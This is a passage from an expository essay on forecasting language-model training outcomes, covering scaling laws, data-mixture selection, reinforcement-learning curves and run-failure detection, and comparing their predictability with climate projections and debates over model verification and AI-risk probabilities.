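The result also depended on averaging three random seeds at each of the smaller budgets. With only one seed, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Because the large Delphi model already existed, the test was out-of-sample but not preregistered, and the team could compare several kinds of hint. Marin had earlier forecast the large model's benchmark performance using the relationship between loss and accuracy in other developers' models. That approach needs no hints, but it assumes that the relationship also holds for models trained on different text.

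The simpler hints, which need only worked solutions, also did well on other model families. Across all the families and tests, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The teacher method requires a teacher that is clearly better at the task and uses the same tokenizer as the model being forecast, as well as access to both models' token probabilities. When the two models came from the same family, the forecasts were poor, partly because the teacher's answers mentioned the hint.

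van Adrichem and colleagues tested hints only on questions with a single written answer. They suggest extending the method to longer tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. They estimate that one attempt by a leading model at such a test costs $3,000 to $5,000, so a forecaster could afford few repetitions. They also expect it to become harder to write tests that have clear, verified solutions and that leading models haven't already mastered.

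## What do small training runs leave out?

The loss forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer has to choose the text before pretraining and usually trains the model further afterwards, for instance on problems whose answers a program can check. Training a series of increasingly large models on one fixed mixture of text gives little evidence about either step, so developers run other small experiments to study them.

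### Choosing the training text

A developer choosing between collections of training text only needs to know which will produce the better large model. Magnusson and colleagues used the models in *DataDecide* to measure how often small runs correctly predict this. For each of 25 collections, they averaged the benchmark scores of three models with a billion parameters, and used these averages to determine the better collection in each of the 300 possible pairs. They then ranked the collections using models with 150 million parameters, each trained with about 2% as much compute. The small-model ranking was correct for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

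How reliable the ranking is depends heavily on the benchmark. The team could rank collections on ARC Easy, a test of school science, with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models used. On BoolQ, the rankings were hardly better than guesses until the team used partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models.

The team also fitted scaling laws to several model sizes and compared the extrapolated scores. For the same compute, none of the eight versions led to better decisions than ranking the collections at a single size. This is probably because extrapolation helps only when one collection overtakes another as models grow, but fitting errors can affect any comparison.

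Changing what was measured improved the predictions more than changing the fitted curve. When the researchers recorded the probability that small models assigned to correct answers, they could predict over 80% of the comparisons on benchmarks including MMLU and HumanEval with 0.01% of the large models' compute. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026) ran small models on expert solutions and measured, for example, how often the expert's next token was among a model's top few predictions. With models of 4 to 90 million parameters, their best measure ranked the 25 collections as well as ordinary benchmark scores did with roughly 10,000 times the compute.

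But Magnusson's team used the same rules for choosing hyperparameters on every collection, whereas a company would tune them for the collection it had chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that the choice of hyperparameters can change which collection does better. They trained models with 125 million parameters on a collection of web text and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original collection did better at one learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

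They explain the reversal by considering a single training step, which changes the test loss by roughly

−aη + bη²

where η is the learning rate. The number a is larger when the step points in a direction that also lowers the test loss, and b depends on how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose a is 1 and b is 4 for one collection, while a is 0.8 and b is 1 for another. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first collection lowers the loss more, by 0.0096 against 0.0079. At 0.1, the second lowers it more, by 0.07 against 0.06.

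Wang's team therefore recommends training the small models at a very low learning rate, typically 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the second term hardly matters. Small models trained this way learn less, but they give a more accurate ranking of the collections. The team tested this on 23 collections, tuning larger models separately for each one. The correlation between the small-model and large-model rankings (1 would mean identical order) rose from below 0.75 at the usual learning rates to above 0.92 at low ones.

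With the usual learning rates, the collections that the small models ranked highest could give a loss more than 0.25 above the best available. In the earlier worked example, a developer starting from C0 would need about 36 times the compute to lower the loss by that much. The evidence stops at models with a billion parameters, because tuning even those for every collection helped bring the total to more than 20,000 training runs.

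Wang's team never trained a model on the same text twice, but developers often repeat their best text because they have so little of it. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a short experiment badly misleading. Suppose a developer has 120 million tokens of excellent text and plans a run of 10 billion tokens, 12% of them drawn from that text. The model will see the excellent text ten times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, it will see only about 60% of that text, and only once. The trial doesn't reveal the harm from repetition, so its results favour using too much of the scarce text.

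Zhou's team corrected this by also cutting the scarce text to one-sixteenth, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run. They then looked for the best mixture of Wikipedia articles and ordinary web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The table gives the error in the predicted share of web text, in percentage points.

| Lengths of trial run, as a share of the full run | Error without matching repetition | Error with matching |
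|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 85 | 10 |
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 9 | 10 |
| 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4 | 5 | 22 |
| 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 | 1 | 11 |

Matching the repetition helps a great deal when the developer can run only the shortest trials, though it made those trials less accurate for the team's smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. With longer trials, the developer can see the best mixture changing and extend the trend, and matching no longer helps. Because the trial models were the same size as the final one, the experiment tested only whether results carry over from short runs to long ones.

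Repetition is one of several reasons a data mixture that suits a small run may not suit a large one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) reports that the ranking of mixtures can change with both model size and the amount of text. Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about using very small models to compare designs, but they think research on data probably needs different techniques.

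Researchers have done less to test whether small models can guide the choice of data for later training. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers selected sets of example answers using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used the same sets to train one with 7 billion. The sets' rankings at the two model sizes had a correlation of 0.82, but this was a single comparison over a small difference in size.

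### Forecasting reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Companies have increased this training quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in its o3 model as in the earlier o1.

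Khatri's team fitted this formula to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. They fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU hours of training and extrapolated it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU hours to 45,000. The later scores closely followed both curves. Three repeated runs of the recipe gave an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling.

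These forecasts extrapolate by factors of 2 and 2.8, compared with 333 for Delphi. They also extend the curve of a run already under way, so the developer has to train the full-size model for a third to half of the planned time before making them. The team did not develop a law for predicting a large model's reinforcement learning from that of smaller models, and leaves this to future work.

A forecast over such a short range may not be difficult. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between them after 5,000 hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 56.4% after 50,000 hours and 58.1% after 100,000. A forecaster who expected no change between those two points would be off by only 1.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the ceiling.

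The formula is more useful for comparing recipes, because the recipe that does better in a short trial can do worse in a long one. Smaller batches and shorter answers gave faster progress at first but had lower ceilings, and the team could detect this from the early part of the curves. However, some recipes became unstable after about 4,000 hours. With smaller batches, the model also kept improving on problems like those in its training while its scores on other benchmarks stagnated, which the fitted scores did not show.

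Other researchers doubt that most runs last long enough to reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the formula with a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the observed part of the curves almost perfectly, but their forecasts diverge because the simpler formula has no ceiling and would eventually predict a score above 100%. The extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

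### Reading the first fifth of a run

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on many more runs. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs from pretraining, fine-tuning (later training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings, a description and parts of the code, then predicts the rest of the curve. The paper compared 11 language models with established forecasting methods, including LC-PFN, a neural network trained to extend learning curves.

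They used a skill score like the one for climate projections, comparing each forecast with one that repeats the last observed value.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly rewards in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared online by individuals and small groups | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A skill of 0.66 means that the typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. On smooth loss curves, a method that used no information about the experiment did almost as well as the best language model. Reward curves are so noisy that it is hard to do better than repeating the last value, and a forecaster needs more information about the experiment. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the description and code as well as the curve and settings, its skill on these curves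 rose from 0.33 to 0.43.

No forecaster reliably recognized runs that would later fail in a test that mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. With 2% of the planned run to go before a failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. With 10% to go, they did so less than 70% of the time. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of the failures. One simple threshold did better, but it used the same measurement that the researchers used to label 38 of the runs as failures.

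Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error in forecasting loss curves by 39%, while letting language models run code and search the literature helped little. A company with a large archive of its own runs therefore has an advantage over outside forecasters.

### When the same compute buys more ability

Even if a developer could forecast each stage of training, the link between pretraining compute and the finished model's ability might change as methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for such changes in about 7,000 released model versions from 2022 to 2026, most of which had received further training after pretraining.

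For each of six benchmarks, the team estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the boundary had not moved, about 2% of the newer models would have scored above it. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than expected, and in later periods the boundary rose mainly for models with the most compute.

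The team estimated that, between the earliest and latest models in the data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Part of the rise probably comes from developers training models of that size on more text, since the estimates hold the number of parameters fixed but let the compute vary. But the larger rise in mathematics fits the team's finding that further training improves mathematics much more than knowledge. Scores could also have risen if some of the newer models' training data included the test questions, but the team checked for this on a recent mathematics competition and found no clear evidence of it.

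The stability on the other benchmarks is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models. The main test compared consecutive periods, most only three months long, and only at levels of compute found in both. In a longer check, on models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still mostly held outside mathematics. But a developer planning a much larger run needs the boundary to hold at levels of compute that no earlier model has reached.

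The pace of improvement can also change. The evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. No series of small training runs was designed to predict that change.

### Many small runs and one large one

Each small run is cheap, but Denain and Wu found that final training accounts for only a minority of companies' spending on research computing. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training or serving users. Lourie and colleagues write that the cost of pretraining research has grown exponentially, even though scaling laws were supposed to make experiments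 cheap.

Outsiders see only a small part of this work. Zhao and colleagues searched the listings of 47,929 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and extracted 4,503 usable training logs, which were often sparse. A stretch of training that had 59 measurements in a well-documented project typically had seven in the shared runs that the team used for testing. When the researchers thinned the better logs to match and allowed for similar noise, they could account for most of the difference in predictability between the two groups. Forecasters outside a company may therefore do worse partly because they have poorer records of the same kind of process.

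Developers themselves have little evidence about how much their largest runs vary by chance. Among the seven larger Delphi runs that Li and Liu reanalysed, only the one at 10^23 FLOPs had no repeats. Repeating it twice would have tripled the compute needed at that scale, whereas all three runs at 10^22 together used less than a third of its compute. Without those repeats, nobody can measure how much the loss would have changed with a different random seed, or how often the forecast would have been within 0.2%. A company that trains its largest model only once has the same problem, even if it repeats its small experiments many times.

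## Does the ability to experiment make a system easier to forecast?

A company that trains its largest model only once can still test its forecasting method on smaller models first. Climate scientists have no smaller version of the Earth to test theirs on, so AI developers seem to have an advantage.

Experiments help a forecaster separate causes. Porian and colleagues, for example, corrected the faults of the 2020 scaling study one at a time. Climate scientists, by contrast, have to infer the separate effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols from a single record.

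Experiments also provide new data for testing a revised forecasting method. Once modellers had used the ice age to correct CESM2, they could no longer use it as an independent test of the corrected version. An AI developer whose formula fails can revise it, train another model and test again. Results also come sooner in AI. In 2026 alone, Marin published forecasts for three large runs, while Hansen's group waited decades to learn how its 1988 scenarios had turned out.

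### Eclipses and rock samples

Astronomers can forecast a solar eclipse centuries ahead without experimenting on the Sun, Earth or Moon. They can do this because they know the law of gravity, only a few bodies matter, and almost nothing from outside disturbs those bodies. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without a theory of gravity, because their records showed a cycle of about 18 years. Observation can replace experiment when a system repeats itself. The climate is not repeating itself at present, because carbon dioxide is rising beyond the levels at which anyone has measured the weather.

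But even unlimited experiments do not guarantee a good forecast. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites research on programs that learn to play Atari games, whose results vary widely when only the random seed changes. A researcher who repeats such a run many times can learn how widely the results vary, but still can't say what result the next run will produce.

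Another weakness of small experiments, well known to hydrologists, is that some properties of a large system cannot be worked out by adding up measurements of small parts. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explain in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that a groundwater model divides the ground into blocks metres or kilometres across, while hydrologists usually measure the rock's properties on a much smaller scale. A solid piece of rock may let almost no water through, for example, while the hillside it came from drains through cracks that the sample missed. Even a hundred careful measurements of solid pieces would then give a precise but badly wrong estimate of how easily water flows through the hillside.

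The 2020 scaling study failed in a similar way. Its small models showed a clear trend, but it partly reflected faults that mattered less in large models. A small-scale result applies to a large system only if that system follows the same law, and a researcher can't establish that from small systems alone.

### Can anyone verify a model?

Oreskes, a historian of science, and her co-authors argued more broadly that nobody can verify (show to be true) a computer model of a natural system, because verification requires a closed system in which every relevant part is known.

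They illustrate this with someone who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere, but it left out something that mattered. A failed forecast is ambiguous in the same way, because either the main theory or one of the many supporting assumptions may be wrong.

A successful forecast is also ambiguous. It does not prove that the model is true, because another model could have made the same prediction, or two errors could have cancelled. Similarly, a writer who stays home when it rains may also stay home on a sunny day, so finding the writer at home does not prove that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues therefore speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests.

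They particularly criticised a common two-step procedure. A modeller adjusts the model to fit half of the data, then "verifies" it against the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modeller adjusts it again, and the second half becomes part of the fit. They called the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cited a review of five studies that checked the predictions of older models, mostly of groundwater. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it had changed unexpectedly.

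Oreskes and colleagues add in passing that many artificial intelligence models are no doubt unverifiable too, and Marin's accurate forecast does not prove that its scaling law is true. But by choosing the text, the design and the compute, a developer can bring a training run much closer to a closed system than a hydrologist can bring an aquifer. This is probably the most important way that control helps a forecast. The benefit lasts only as long as the developer keeps those choices fixed, and Marin changed the training text partway through its largest run.

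Some replies to the 1994 paper accept its logic but set a more modest standard. In *Testing ecological models*, the ecologist Rykiel (1996) argues that a model is valid if it meets a stated standard of accuracy for a stated use under stated conditions. If the conditions change, the model needs a new test, but if it fails, it remains valid where it passed before. He also points out that a model can predict well even if it misrepresents the mechanism. This matters for scaling laws, which describe how loss falls without explaining why.

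The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects even to the word "confirmed". Modellers know that parts of their models are false, because they simplify them deliberately. They can instead test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, though past successes may have little bearing on a new purpose. She had earlier applied this idea to climate models in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who held that a good fit to observations confirms the models themselves.

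Parker also distinguishes a model that achieves its purpose on one occasion from one that is very likely to achieve it whenever people use it in a certain way. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is evidence of success on one occasion. To show the method is reliable, a company would have to report a series of such forecasts, including the failures.

Whether anyone can collect such a series depends on the quantity being forecast. *Escape from model land* (2019), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, quotes a distinction between "weather-like" tasks, where users can more or less measure whether a model is good enough, and "climate-like" tasks, where they cannot fully evaluate the forecasts. A weather forecaster can compare thousands of forecasts with the next day's weather. By this standard, forecasting the loss of a medium-sized language model is weather-like, but forecasting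 what AI will do to society is climate-like no matter how many small models a company trains.

### How predictable is AI?

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in 2022 that some aspects of language models are highly predictable and others highly unpredictable. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and average performance across many tasks tends to improve with it, so companies can invest in larger models with some confidence. But specific abilities can appear abruptly. The team compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

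The comparison leaves out the team's own point that a developer may not know which abilities to test, whereas a weather forecaster knows in advance to predict temperature and rainfall. The makers of the game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Even with a perfect method for extrapolating benchmark scores, developers can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

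Leaders of AI companies tend to emphasize what is predictable. In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the scaling laws behind this relationship hold over many orders of magnitude. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that more than a decade of evidence supports scaling laws. He expects that if they hold for another year or two, AI will be comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

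This view has predicted the direction of progress well. Amodei points out that within four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Someone who judged AI only by what it could do at the start of that period would have badly underestimated what it could do by the end.

But the experiments behind scaling laws mostly measure loss. Altman gives no unit for intelligence, so nobody can calculate how far his rule is from the truth. Amodei's forecast also depends on how much compute it takes to make a model as capable as a genius, and no fitted curve gives that amount. He may well be right, but the small error in Marin's loss forecast is not evidence about the date he predicts.

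Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are sceptical of a different kind of forecast, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events or a reliable theory, and that extinction from AI has neither. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters.

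Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids because the system is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can fit the relationship between size and frequency and extend it to impacts larger than any they have seen. Fitting a scaling law to small models is very similar. Their objection therefore applies only weakly to forecasts of loss, where developers also have many small cases and can check the larger ones. It applies much more strongly to forecasts of catastrophe, because there is no series of smaller extinctions caused by AI to extrapolate from.

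A good record on everyday events doesn't help much either, because even an excellent one can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the chance of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

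Governments still have to decide what to do, and a stated probability is at least easier to criticize than an unstated one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and that expert judgement may be the best available. He recommends that analysts also express uncertainty in ways that do not require a single probability.

Few authors directly compare AI forecasts with climate projections. More of them borrow an image, as Ganguli's team did, or a tool. *GATE* (2025), for example, is an integrated assessment model of AI automation. Climate economists use such models to connect emissions and warming with the economy, while *GATE* connects computing power with automation, investment and growth. Its users choose the assumptions, so its results are conditional, as climate projections are.

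### A matched comparison

The table compares forecasts described in earlier sections. The first two rows concern the same large Delphi model.

| Quantity | What is held fixed | Reach beyond the data | Lead time | Error | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Recipe, training text and test text | 333 times the compute | One training run | 0.2% | One run at this distance, six at shorter distances |
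| Benchmark score (GSM8K, using hints) | Recipe, training text and questions | 1,000 times the compute | None, as the model already existed | Within 3 points of a score of 25.9% | One large model |
| Global mean temperature (17 projections) | Physical laws, but not emissions or eruptions | Higher carbon dioxide than in any year of the temperature record | Mostly decades | About 31% of the warming, on average | One planet, over overlapping periods |

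The percentages in the error column depend on what each error is divided by, so they don't show that loss is over a hundred times easier to forecast than temperature. By 2017, Scenario B had overestimated the warming since 1988 by roughly 0.3°C. That is 54% of the warming but only 0.1% of the Earth's average temperature of about 288 kelvin, measured from absolute zero. The 0.1% figure is half of Marin's error. No one can convert a unit of loss into degrees, or say what amount of loss matters as much as a given number of degrees.

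A skill score against a no-change forecast puts all three methods on a common scale without units. The loss forecast in the earlier worked example scores 0.99, the benchmark forecast scores almost 0.9, and the temperature projections average 0.69. All three methods are much better than assuming no change.

The three scores don't show that the tasks are equally hard, or that the methods rank in that order. The score rises with the size of the change, even if the forecast gets no more accurate. In the worked example, an error of 0.02 in the loss gives a score of 0.89 at ten times the compute and 0.94 at 333 times. The 0.69 is also an average that includes failures, while the other two scores come from single forecasts. Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection scored 0.91 on its own.

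A skill score also doesn't show whether a forecast succeeded by luck. A method that comes close only half the time has a one-in-two chance of passing its first test, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten independent tests in a row. Marin's single success at full distance therefore can't establish how reliable its method is. The seventeen temperature projections are not independent of one another, so they are weaker evidence than seventeen independent tests would be.

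Lead time may explain more of the difference than experiments do. Hansen's group forecast the effect of Pinatubo about a year ahead, using a rough measurement of the forcing, and came within about 0.1°C of the observed cooling. AI forecasts would also get worse with a longer lead time, because recipes improve. Within months, improvements to Marin's recipe were many times larger than the 0.2% error. Nobody has published a forecast of loss 30 years ahead to compare with Hansen's scenarios, and no developer would expect to be using the same recipe by then.

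### Rival curves and rival climates

Researchers in both fields have to choose between models that fit the known data equally well. Two scaling laws with different loss floors can both fit the small runs but predict different losses at larger scales, just as two climate models with different sensitivities can both match past warming but predict different amounts of future warming.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which theory is right. Oreskes and colleagues observe that scientists then choose using criteria such as simplicity, which may not lead them to the truth. For instance, a developer might prefer the formula with fewer fitted numbers, but that formula may not describe how language models behave.

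Climate scientists can narrow the choice with physics. Laboratory measurements, satellites and changes in shipping provide separate evidence about clouds and aerosols, so scientists can't give them whatever effect makes the temperatures match. They can also test a model on a very different climate, as Zhu's team did with the ice age. Some modellers are trying to make tuning less subjective. Quanta Magazine reports that Tapio Schneider set up the Climate Modeling Alliance in 2019 partly so that computers could learn the best parameter values from data, which requires much more information about different types of cloud.

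AI developers have less theory to draw on than climate scientists, but only the developers can run an experiment where the curves diverge. Training one extra model beyond the fitted range can help to tell the curves apart, at a small fraction of the final run's cost.

This remedy is hardest to apply to the largest models. If the fit already includes the biggest run anyone can afford, a run ten times larger is about 17 months away at the recent rate of growth. If the training recipe has changed by then, the larger run would no longer be a clean test of either curve.
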